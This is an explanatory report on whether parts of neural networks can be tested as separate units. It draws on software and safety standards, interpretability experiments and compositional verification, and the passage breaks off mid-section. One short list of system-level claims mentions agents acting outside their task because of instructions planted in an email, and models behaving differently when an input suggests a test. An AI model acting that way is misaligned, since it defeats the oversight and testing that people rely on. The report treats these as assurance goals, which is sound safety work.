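# What counts as a separately testable unit inside a neural network

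## Unit testing in software, and the parts of a neural network

Unit testing means checking small pieces of a computer program one at a time before combining them. Programmers were doing this by 1956, when H. D. Benington described how those working on SAGE, an American air-defence system, tested each subprogram against its specification and then tested the assembled parts. The safety standards for medical devices and cars still follow that order.

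Neural networks, like other software, have parts. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, contain layers, attention heads and neurons, and researchers can switch these off or swap their contents and watch what changes. It is much less clear whether anyone can test one of these parts alone and learn from the result how the complete system will behave. In this report, a *part* is any piece of a network or system. A part is a *unit* only if someone can test it on its own and learn something about the whole from the result.

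### One small program, three levels of test

An imaginary program that calculates painkiller doses on a hospital ward has three functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and return an output. `read_weight` takes what the nurse typed and returns a number. `dose` takes a weight in kilograms and returns a dose in milligrams. `print_label` prints that dose on a sticker.

A *specification* is a statement, made before the test, of what a part should output for each permitted input. The specification for `dose` was written before the function itself. For a weight from 3 to 150 kilograms, `dose` should return 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. For any other input, it should return an error.

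A unit test calls `dose` and nothing else. `dose` should return 300 for an input of 20, 1,000 for 80 (because 1,200 is over the cap), and an error for 2.9 or −5. The test can run without a nurse or a printer. NASA's *Software Test Estimation and Testing Levels* states that developers usually run unit tests in isolation, with "drivers" that call the unit and "stubs" that replace whatever the unit would normally call.

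An integration test runs the functions together. Suppose `read_weight` returns the number exactly as typed, and a nurse types a child's weight in pounds. Forty-four pounds is about 20 kilograms, so the right dose is about 300 mg, but `dose` receives 44 and returns 660. Both functions can pass their unit tests, because `read_weight` reads numbers correctly and `dose` multiplies correctly. Only a test of the two together will show the mismatch in units.

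A system test runs the complete program, ideally on the ward's own computer and printer. If the sticker has room for only three digits, 1,000 mg prints as 100 mg, and only a test that includes the printer can catch the error. What NASA calls an acceptance test is a system test, usually run when engineers combine the tested software with the flight hardware.

Each level also checks the software against a different document. ISTQB's *Automotive Software Tester Syllabus* (2025) describes the levels used in Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how car-industry suppliers develop software. Testers compare units with the detailed design, the integrated software with the architecture, and the finished software with the original requirements. Passing the tests at one level doesn't show that the software will pass at the next. Google made small unit tests a routine part of its developers' work,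 but according to Graves in *Larger Testing*, it also relies on many larger tests.

### Why a passed unit test is informative

The tests of `dose` above cover four of endlessly many possible inputs, so an engineer needs a reason to believe anything about how it behaves on the rest.

Much of the answer is the specification, which gives the right output for every weight, including those nobody tries. The tester can therefore look for the inputs most likely to cause errors. *SWE-062*, NASA's handbook page on unit testing, calls for testing maximum and minimum values, invalid values, and empty or corrupt data. It also calls for setting the success criteria before running any tests, and for getting identical results when a test is repeated under the same conditions.

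The code also helps because `dose` has only a few branches (too light, too heavy, under the cap, over the cap), and a tester can choose inputs that make each one run. Engineers measure this as branch coverage, and NASA requires a stricter related measure for safety-critical code. Inside a branch the function does one multiplication, so a correct answer at 20 kilograms is a good reason to expect a correct answer at 21. Without such a reason, four passing tests would show only that the function works for those four inputs. Gaps in the tested range do cause failures. NASA's recorded lessons include one from Mars Polar Lander, where logic errors went unnoticed because the tests did not cover the full range of values the software's parameters could take in operation.

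A function also has an interface, the agreed list of what goes in and what comes out. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, advises them to specify the types of inputs and outputs and the behaviour for both correct and incorrect parameters. `dose` affects the rest of the program only through the one number it returns. If the interface of `read_weight` had included the words "in kilograms", a reader could have found the pounds error without running any code.

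Isolation, the last ingredient, is the one that ordinary programs most easily lack. `dose` could pass every test and still fail on the ward if another function overwrote its memory while it ran. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, lists the ways one piece of car software can disturb another: shared memory, timing (one piece blocks another or takes its share of the processor), and faulty communication. It advises against linking blocks of code through global variables, which are values that any function can read and change. Where the stakes are high, engineers build some of the isolation that makes a unit test meaningful. They divide the memory into partitions and have the hardware block writes across the boundary, accepting some extra complexity and some loss of speed.

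### What two safety standards call a unit

The word "unit" is ambiguous even in software. A 1990 IEEE glossary, which NASA still quotes, gives it three meanings: a "separately testable element specified in the design", a logically separable part of a program, and a component that nobody has divided further. These meanings don't always coincide, since a piece of code can be undivided but impractical to test alone.

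IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the last meaning. It defines a software unit as a "software item that is not subdivided into other items", where an item is any identifiable part of a program. The Johner Institute stresses that this means a part the manufacturer has not divided further, even if it could be divided. A manufacturer may therefore treat a single class in the code, or a whole package, as a unit. How the units must be verified depends on the software's safety class. By the Johner Institute's account, manufacturers can skip unit verification in safety class A, can set criteria that are checked by reading the source code in class B, and must run tests on the units in class C. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) puts integration testing after work on the units, and testing of the complete software system after integration.

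ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a unit partly by its testability. Coders Kitchen, a software-testing blog, quotes the standard's definition of a unit as an "atomic level software component of the software architecture" that can undergo stand-alone testing. The blog takes "atomic" to mean that the architects decided not to divide the component further, much as the Johner Institute reads IEC 62304. It takes "stand-alone" to mean that a tester can test the component fully without any other part of the architecture. In the vocabulary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an architecture identifies the building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces, and allocates requirements to each block.

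Under both standards, then, the units come from a design that people made, and no one is expected to find them by examining a finished program. The Johner Institute says that IEC 62304 does not accept an entirely "retrospective description" of them. The insides of a neural network, however, can only be described retrospectively.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers have studied its internal parts more often than those of almost any other model.

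The model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*: the running vector at each token position, which every later part reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through 12 layers, one after another. Each layer holds 12 attention heads and one MLP block (the name stands for "multilayer perceptron"), and updates the stream in two steps:

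x ← x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + head₁₂(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Here x stands for the stream at all positions together. The formulas leave out a small rescaling of x before each step.

An *attention head* moves information from some token positions to others. At each position, it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, which sum to one. It then adds to the stream a weighted average of what it read at those positions. In "The capital of France is", a head can carry information about France to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word.

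The *MLP block* processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, multiplies its own output vector by the result, and adds that to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into 50,257 scores, called *logits*, one for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The surrounding program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 36,864 neurons and about 124 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what these parts do.

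Heads and neurons have definite places in the network, but they are rather like functions in a program that all communicate through one global variable. A head in layer 9, for example, reads the sum of everything that the embedding and the parts of the first eight layers have added, with no label to show which part added what.

Training set the network's parts, so nobody wrote them to a specification. Programmers did write the code that multiplies the matrices, and they can unit-test it, but a pass shows only that the multiplication is right, not what the learned weights make a particular head do. Those weights start random. During training the model predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts all the weights a little to make the correct tokens more probable. Later rounds of training, on people's ratings or on success at tasks, also score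 what the whole model produces. Nobody states at any stage what the seventh head in layer 5 is for. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) write in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that in software trained from end to end like this, the unit level in the conventional sense "no longer exists".

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers who want to know what a part does therefore have to experiment on the finished network. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment.

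*Ablation* means replacing a part's output with a neutral value and seeing what changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given "The capital of France is" assigns "Paris" a probability of 80 percent. If that probability falls to 30 percent when one attention head's output is set to zero, or to its average over many unrelated texts, the prediction depended on that head. The choice of neutral value matters because an output of zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Part of the drop would then come from the unusual replacement, not from losing what the head normally supplies.

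*Activation patching* replaces a part's output on one input with its output on another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and records what one MLP block adds at the position of "Italy". The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of France is", substituting the recorded output at the position of "France". If the logit for "Rome" rises and the logit for "Paris" falls, that block's output carries some of what distinguishes the two countries. Because the replacement comes from a real run, it is usually closer than a zero to what the later layers normally receive. The result is narrower, however, because both sentences ask for a capital, so the experiment cannot be used to identify which parts register that a capital is wanted.

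Unlike in the unit test of `dose`, the part in these experiments stays inside the running network, and the researcher reads the effect at the network's output. Another difference is that a result such as "Paris fell to 30 percent" is a measurement, which counts as a pass or a fail only if the researcher stated beforehand what the head should do.

### Claims about the complete system

People who deploy an AI system mostly want assurance about something larger than a head. A *system-level claim* is a claim about what the complete deployed system does or never does, over a stated range of inputs. For an agent, the complete system includes the *scaffold*, the software around the language model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Some claims of this kind that people care about are:

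- This agent does not act outside its authorised task.
- This chatbot never gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the language or disguise of the request.
- This model follows the same rules when its input suggests a test as when its input suggests real use.

Such claims depend heavily on the range of inputs they cover. An agent that tidies a calendar may open an email in which a stranger has planted instructions, and the first claim has to hold for that email too. Nobody can list all such emails in advance, so testing the complete system on examples, however many, leaves most of the range untested.

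In the dosing program, facts about the parts can prove a claim about the whole system. Suppose the claim is that no sticker ever shows more than 1,000 mg. An engineer can establish that `dose` never returns more than 1,000, that `print_label` prints exactly the number it receives, and that `print_label` gets numbers only from `dose`. Together, these facts prove the claim for every patient, including patients nobody thought of.

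Several kinds of parts in and around a neural network are candidates for the role that functions play in a program, though possibly none can fill it. Inside the network, these are layers, attention heads, circuits (groups of parts that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour), and the features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the first one's activity. The components of the scaffold around the model are also candidates.

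## What a part must satisfy to be testable on its own

Running part of a neural network alone tests it only if we have stated which outputs would be wrong and the inputs resemble those the part receives inside the model. An MLP block copied out of GPT-2 small, for example, will return an output for any input of the right size, even random noise, which may look nothing like its usual inputs. Even a correct output would mean little without some way to relate it to the behaviour of the whole model.

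A part is testable on its own if it meets five conditions: boundary, specification, isolation, stability and composability. The list draws on what software engineers expect of a unit and on difficulties researchers have met in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. It does not come from any single standard or paper.

### The five conditions

*Boundary* means that someone decides what belongs to the part before seeing the test's result. `dose` passes because the programmer fixed its first and last lines before anyone called it. A single attention head also passes, because the network's design determines which weights belong to it. A group of heads can fail. Suppose a researcher ablates the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, keeps the ten whose removal most damages answers about capital cities, and then reports from the same data that these ten matter for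 capital cities. Choosing the heads this way nearly guarantees that result. The usual remedy is to choose the heads on one set of questions and test them on another.

*Specification* means that the correct output is stated in advance. `dose` has a rule for every weight. A pedestrian detector has no comparable rules, and Salay and colleagues doubt that it could, because people learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For instance, if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, a program can reject any detection taller than that. Researchers usually label a part of a network after looking at what it responds to, so a label such as "this head copies names" is at first a description. It becomes a specification when someone uses it to predict the head's output on new inputs and agrees to count a wrong prediction as a failure.

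*Isolation* means that the part can run alone on inputs like those it receives in use. A tester knows that `dose` will receive a number somebody typed, and can supply any such number. Realistic inputs for the MLP block are harder to supply. A researcher can record the vectors that reach the block while the model processes real text, which is better than using noise, but those vectors depend on the texts and on the earlier layers. An unfamiliar kind of text, or a change to an earlier layer, can produce vectors unlike any in the recording, and nobody can write out the block's permitted inputs as one can write "from 3 to 150 kilograms".

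*Stability* means that a tester can find the same part again on other inputs, in other training runs and in later versions. The function `dose` keeps its name between versions, and a programmer can tell when to retest it by checking which lines have changed. In 2017, Salay and colleagues argued that even if researchers can read a network trained from end to end as a set of units with distinct functions, retraining it on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily. Training can also produce networks that behave alike but differ greatly inside, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Salay and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment, but researchers have since measured how consistently the same parts recur across examples of a task. A retrained network still has a head at "layer 7, head 5", but that head may do something different.

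*Composability* means that the result can be used in a *composition rule*, an inference from results about parts to a result about the whole. The proof that no sticker shows more than 1,000 mg used such a rule, and `dose` supplied one of its premises. Ablation results often have no such rule. If a model needs at least one of two heads to answer "Paris", and either is enough, removing one at a time leaves the answer unchanged but removing both destroys it. The two separate ablations, though correctly measured, therefore don't show that the model can do without both heads. Composition rules that work generally need contracts, which state what each part assumes and guarantees, and some account of how errors accumulate.

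Running a part separately requires only a boundary and some input of the right shape, so almost every piece of a neural network can be run separately. Far fewer pieces have a stated correct output, and even fewer have one that supports a conclusion about the model.

### A sorting function and a traffic-sign classifier

A sorting function takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. Its specification requires that each number in the output be no larger than the next, and that the output contain exactly the numbers that went in, repeats included. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A tester can check both requirements on lists that nobody has sorted before, so a computer can generate and check thousands of them. The function needs only the list, so it is easy to isolate, and its boundary and versions are as clear as those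 of `dose`.

Verified results about the sorting function can also be combined with results about other parts. Binary search looks at the middle item of a list, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It works only on a sorted list, which is what the sorting function produces. An engineer who has verified both functions can therefore conclude that the search will find any number the list contains.

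A complete trained classifier meets these requirements less well, though better than one might expect. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) describes a small one, trained at the car-parts maker Continental, that sorts 48-by-48-pixel images into 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2 percent accuracy. Its boundary is clear because an image goes in, scores come out, and every learned weight lies between them. It runs on image files without a car, although the test images have to resemble what a car's camera would record. The file of weights stays the same until someone retrains the classifier, which gives the engineers a new classifier to test.

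The classifier falls short on specification. The test labels give the right answer only for the test images. No rule covers every arrangement of pixels, so a tester who produces a new image needs a person or a simulator to label it. This also weakens composability. An engineer can infer from the 98.2 percent accuracy that the classifier will misread about 18 of every 1,000 similar signs, and can design the rest of the car to cope with that. But the engineer cannot tell whether it will read a particular sign correctly, or whether the 18 errors will all fall on the same speed limit in the rain.

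### The whole trained model as the smallest unit

One layer of the same classifier also has a boundary, but there are no labels for its output. Training scores only the model's final output, so only there has anyone specified what counts as correct. This is the main reason to think that the whole trained model is the smallest part engineers can accurately call a unit.

Researchers in the car industry came to this view by trying to apply ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that requires stand-alone testing of units. Its software part lists 75 techniques, 34 of which concern units. Salay and colleagues treated a learned model as one unit and checked whether each of the 34 applied. About 40 percent did not apply at all. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a set of weights. Most of the techniques that carried over unchanged were black-box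 techniques, such as trying boundary values, which don't depend on how a unit works inside. One of the exceptions was fault injection, where a tester breaks connections or changes weights at random to see what happens. However, many of the highly recommended techniques that still applied belonged to the standard's lower risk levels, where assurance matters least.

They also pointed out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers specify a component completely before verifying it against that specification. A training set cannot serve as the specification because it is necessarily incomplete, and it may under-represent the rare situations in which people get hurt.

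*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops with Swedish automotive experts. The experts left open whether a deep neural network counts under ISO 26262 as an individual software unit or as a component, and they could not say what the standard's requirement for complete test coverage means for a network. In a survey of 49 practitioners, 29 agreed that their organisations find it particularly difficult to verify features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The survey used a convenience sample from the summer of 2017, so its figures matter less now than the question about units.

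Assurance guidance for robots and autonomous systems treats the whole model as the unit to test, without much discussion. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* sets the objective of demonstrating that "the learned model satisfies the defined safety requirements" in every defined operating scenario, with test data kept separate from the data used for learning. It mentions the model's internals only as something that may be hard to analyse.

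A tester who accepts this boundary can still learn more than a single accuracy figure shows by dividing the inputs instead of the network. Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* states that such networks "cannot easily be tested at the unit level". It instead groups the test images by features that people recognise, such as a pedestrian's clothing, skin colour or position, and scores each group separately. In a driving simulator, the researchers moved one pedestrian around an otherwise fixed scene and scored a trained network at each position. The network did better when the pedestrian was nearby, as they expected, but the pattern was lopsided, so distance was not the only cause. The method identifies inputs on which the network does poorly, but it does not always explain why, because a low score for one feature may come from a combination of position,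 contrast and something blocking the view.

Drawing the boundary this wide makes faults harder to locate. Unit tests are useful to programmers largely because a failure points to a small piece of code, but a failed test of a complete model doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. In the extreme case, where a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, the unit test is nearly the same as the system test. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 restricts the size of components to guard against architectures with only one, and they advise against encouraging end-to-end learning in cars.

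### Dividing the system, and dividing the network

They recommended keeping learned models inside an architecture that people have programmed. Where engineers can specify a function completely, the standard could require ordinary code. It would allow learned models for tasks such as perception, but only with safeguards. Engineers could train several recognisers on different data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a possible error, or they could restrict the model to a "safety envelope" of known safe actions.

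The Swedish workshops discussed a similar design, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. A supervising component monitors the network's inputs. If an input looks unlike the training data, the supervisor hands control to a fallback that contains no machine learning and that engineers can develop and test in the traditional way. A claim about the car then depends on the supervisor recognising unfamiliar images, rather than on the network being right about every image, but nobody has a complete specification of "unfamiliar" either. A cage built for one system may also not suit another.

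Schwalbe and Schels went further and proposed dividing the trained network itself. Their starting point is that a network trained on one task often represents recognisable concepts along the way. Let *a* be the list of numbers that a layer produces for some image. A concept such as "contains the digit 3" then corresponds to a list of weights *w* and a threshold *t*, chosen so that

w · a > t

holds when the image contains a 3 and fails when it does not. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If *w* exists, an engineer can read the concept off as an extra output in the middle of the network.

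They describe two uses for such outputs. In *concept enforcement*, engineers choose the concepts a task should involve, write rules about them ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian"), check the rules with automatic solvers, and retrain the network where it breaks them. In *modularisation*, they remove weak connections, split the network at points where the intermediate output has a clear meaning, retrain the pieces if necessary, and assess each smaller network separately.

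Both proposals address the conditions that are hardest for inner parts to meet. An engineer writes a specification by requiring in advance that some output be high exactly when the image contains a 3. Requiring the same output after retraining would help with stability, because the next version would have a corresponding part by design. Rules about heads and pedestrians could serve as premises in an argument about the whole network.

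The experiment used the traffic-sign classifier and covered only the search for concepts. The researchers looked for digits on speed-limit signs in the output of the classifier's third block of layers. They scored each result by dividing the area where the predicted and true locations overlapped by the total area that either covered, so a perfect score would be 1. For the digit 3, the best training method they compared averaged 0.47 over ten runs. That method included a preliminary round in which the detector learned to tell image patches with the digit from patches without it, at about 91 percent accuracy. Without that round, the same method scored 0.09.

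The network contained something resembling "3" even though nobody had trained it to report digits. This is encouraging, but the detector located it rather poorly. If the network were cut at that point, the back half would depend on digits that the front half often gets wrong. Any proof about the back half that assumed correct digits would not apply to a good share of real images. Splitting the classifier, proving rules about the pieces, and moving from traffic signs to pedestrians all remained proposals.

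### Current standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices

Since then, committees have written standards specifically for AI. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to systems that contain learned models. Its examples of an "AI element" are the trained model and the AI system around it. It separates testing the AI component, integrating the AI system and validating the system's safety. This keeps the order of unit, integration and system tests, with the model at the lowest level. A three-page informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks.

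According to the introduction to the same document, ISO cannot yet give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its system is safe.

Aviation has the plainest statement of the whole-model view. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft guideline from SAE International and EUROCAE for aircraft and air-traffic equipment, introduces the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The constituent is "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". The committee's reason is that engineers can trace source code in ordinary avionics back to a functional requirement, but cannot do this with the low-level design that training produces. The data processing is included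 because the model's output depends on it.

The draft offsets this wide boundary with a narrow scope. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and engineers may not use it for functions at aviation's two most demanding assurance levels. The committee has deferred reinforcement learning to a second issue. After the first ballot, it had about 1,800 comments to work through and aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the guideline as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

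In medicine, the texts published in 2026 divide the subject mainly by activity. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) covers data management. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, covers a device's whole life cycle. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but excluded devices that use a large language model or other generative AI.

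IEC 62304, the standard that lets a manufacturer decide where to stop dividing software into units, is being revised. According to NSF's *IEC 62304 draft of the 2nd edition*, the new text would add a development life cycle for AI and replace the three safety classes with two levels. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that it was still a committee draft in mid-2026 and that publication may slip to 2029. The medical guidance excludes language models by name, and the aviation draft excludes the reinforcement learning used in most chatbots, so the new rules largely don't cover the models that interpretability researchers study most.

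### Mock testing of data preparation and model design

Software engineers have also drawn a boundary outside the trained network, between the code that prepares the data and the code that defines the model. If training goes wrong, the fault may be in either. In *Mock Deep Testing*, Manke, Wardat and colleagues (2025) test the two pieces separately by giving each a *mock*, a simple stand-in for the other, much like the stubs in ordinary unit testing.

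The tool KUnit works with Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. The programmer first fills in an interface with the number of input features, their data type, the task and the type of network that will do it. From this, KUnit generates a mock model and mock data. The mock model has an input layer, one hidden layer with as many neurons as there are features, and an output layer suited to the task. The mock data are clean synthetic examples, ten per feature if the task is to predict a number and 100 per class if it is to classify. KUnit then looks for 15 types of fault, seven in the data and eight in the model.

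In one example, a program predicts the selling price of trucks from seven features. During training, it reported its error as "not a number", which can be caused by a missing value in the data or by a model that adjusts its weights too aggressively. When the programmer ran the real data through a mock model, the same failure occurred, and KUnit reported a missing value. The programmer also ran the real model on mock data, and its error swung up and down, a sign of a badly chosen learning rate or training algorithm. Both the data and the model had faults, and the programmer could find the one in the model without first repairing the data.

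Manke and colleagues tried KUnit on 50 faulty programs, most of them from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. It detected 10 of the 12 faults in data preparation and 53 of the 62 in model design. It caught 50 of the 53 model-design faults that lay in a written design choice, such as the wrong loss function or the wrong type of output layer, but three of the nine that appear only as unstable or slow training.

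They also compared KUnit with DeepDiagnosis, an existing tool that monitors the real model while it trains on the real data. In the 22 programs with faults on only one side, the two tools found the same problems. Another 25 programs had faults on both sides, and KUnit assigned the errors to the correct side in all of them. DeepDiagnosis found the data faults in seven of these, reported a numerical error in five without locating its source, and found nothing in 13. The faults in the last three programs depended on the range of values in the real data. The mock data did not reproduce that range, so KUnit could not detect these faults, while DeepDiagnosis caught two. The isolation condition therefore failed in three of the 50 programs.

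In a study with 36 graduate students and professionals, participants took 12 minutes on average to debug a program with KUnit and 15 with DeepDiagnosis. They accepted and repaired all 25 data faults that KUnit reported and 38 of the 42 model faults. Two participants dismissed the other four as false alarms. One preferred a different type of output layer, to leave room for more classes later. The other preferred to judge training stability every 10 passes through the data, not every five as KUnit does.

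Data preparation and model design meet most of the five conditions because both are ordinary code written by people, the interface between them is explicit, and the library's documentation supplies much of the specification. Manke and colleagues left out faults such as overfitting, where a model fits its training examples well but new ones badly, because finding them requires the real model and the real data together. KUnit never combines the two, so none of its tests check the weights the model will learn.

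## How results about parts combine into a result about the whole

Passed unit tests support a claim about a complete system only as part of a longer argument:

1. Each part meets its specification.
2. The connections between the parts match the design.
3. Any system with such parts and such connections has a certain property.
4. So this system has that property.

The third line is the composition rule. In the proof that no sticker shows more than 1,000 mg, the rule is that copying a number doesn't make it larger, which is so simple that people would normally leave it unstated.

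Unit tests provide evidence only for the first line. Suppose a programmer adds a reprint button that sends `print_label` whatever number the nurse types. `dose` and `print_label` still pass their unit tests, but a sticker can now show 5,000 mg because the connections have changed. The mix-up of pounds and kilograms is a fault in the third line. The specifications of `read_weight` and `dose` allow a weight in pounds, so they don't imply that the child gets the right dose.

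### The assume-guarantee rule

Engineers can get a valid third line by writing a contract for each part, with its assumptions and guarantees. The simplest rule covers two parts. If M₁ guarantees a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then together they guarantee P. In symbols, with each contract as a triple of assumption, part and guarantee:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩

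therefore ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

Here "true" means that the part needs no assumption, and ‖ means that the two parts run connected. Let M₁ be `dose`, P the claim that the child gets the right dose, and A the assumption that the incoming number is the child's weight in kilograms. `dose` meets its contract, but `read_weight` does not guarantee A, because it passes on whatever the nurse typed. An engineer who tries to show that the second triple holds will find this fault.

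Two parts can also depend on each other, so that each one's assumption is the other's guarantee. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that rules for such cases need an inductive argument, for example over time. Otherwise, both parts could fail from the start and neither would have broken its contract. In an induction over time, the engineer proves that both parts start correctly, and that each stays correct for one more moment if the other has been correct so far.

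The method works well when people have defined every part. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply it to protocols that keep databases consistent. In two-phase commit, several servers must either all save a transaction or all cancel it. Each server signals a central manager when it is ready, and the manager orders them to save only if all are ready. Dardik and Kang split a simplified version into the servers and the manager, and give each a contract. They prove each contract with a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step that part can take. Together, the statements prove that no server ever saves a transaction that another has cancelled, however many servers there are. With some manual work, the method also succeeded on a MongoDB protocol that existing automatic techniques could not handle.

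A proof can cover all of the manager's possible steps because they fit on half a page. An image classifier has no description that short, and its possible inputs are all the pictures a camera could take.

### Systems with a neural network as one component

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues worked through an example of a car with automatic emergency braking. The property P is that whenever the traffic light is red, the car's speed reaches zero within three seconds. They leave out the distance to the light for simplicity. M₁ consists of the brakes and the vehicle, and its contract is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the classifier's output is "red". Engineers can check this contract with standard tools. M₂ is the classifier, which would have to output "red" whenever the light is red.

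Nobody can prove that a network labels every image correctly, so researchers have proposed proving it for regions. An algorithm groups training images that lie close together and share a label. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every point within some distance of the group's centre, including untested points. The researchers had already used this method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks take only five numbers as input, and proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these, the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer.

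The conclusion about the car would hold only for images inside proved regions. For other images, they suggest a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and triggers a fail-safe action, much like the safety cage from the Swedish workshops. The proofs also show only that the network gives the same label to every image in a region. The claim that this label is correct for all of them is a hypothesis based on nearby training images.

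Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculated what the rest of a system requires of its neural network. They studied an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a photograph of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

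The analysis left out the network and allowed its estimates to take any value. An algorithm worked backwards from the unsafe positions to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe. The result is called the *weakest assumption*, and a network makes the system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption. With distance and angle each divided into three bands, the assumption is a state machine with 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and the plane.

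This gives a learned component the specification it usually lacks. The specification is more lenient than requiring a correct position estimate. If the plane is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because each makes the controller turn left. Testers can check the network against such rules one image at a time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove the second triple, that the network satisfies A. They call a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. Instead, they monitor the assumption while the system runs and stop the system whenever the estimates violate it. This makes the complete system safe, but it may stop the plane often. From error rates measured on 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey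 gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network.

Verifying components without a composition rule can leave the safety of the whole system unproven, as it did with ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu uses 45 small neural networks to advise an aircraft whether to turn, and for years researchers proved properties of these networks one at a time. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties don't prove that the aircraft won't collide. That also depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise in the following seconds.

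Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks together with a model of the two aircraft. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions and speeds to a grid and searched backwards from near-collisions (separations of less than 500 feet). The search found near-collisions within about a minute, and these also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turned it back.

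They proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found another near-collision in the original system at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. Random testing of the whole system would easily have missed some of these failures. When the two aircraft were also changing height relative to each other, 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 0.07 failures per batch, so at least 93 batches contained none.

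Results about parts support even weaker conclusions about systems built around large language models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that neither good benchmark scores nor formally verified properties of a model establish how a vehicle or robot containing it will behave. They recommend using contracts for such models to record what engineers assume and intend, not as guarantees. Their design relies on monitors and a simpler, verified controller that can take over. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, engineers would know what A is but would have to enforce it while the system runs.

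### A composition rule for error rates

Networks rarely guarantee anything outright, but engineers can measure how often they err. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give a rule for combining such rates. Their parts are stretches of operation, such as 20 time steps in bright light. For each stretch C they write

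{φ} C {ψ} {ε}

This means that if the plane's starting position satisfies condition φ, the stretch ends in an accident with probability at most ε, and otherwise leaves the plane in a position that satisfies ψ. (Strictly, φ and ψ are conditions on how likely each position is.) Suppose the next stretch has conditions φ′ and ψ′ and error rate ε′. If ψ implies φ′, the probability of an accident in the two together is at most

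1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

Two stretches with a rate of 0.05 each give 0.0975. Ten in a row give 0.40.

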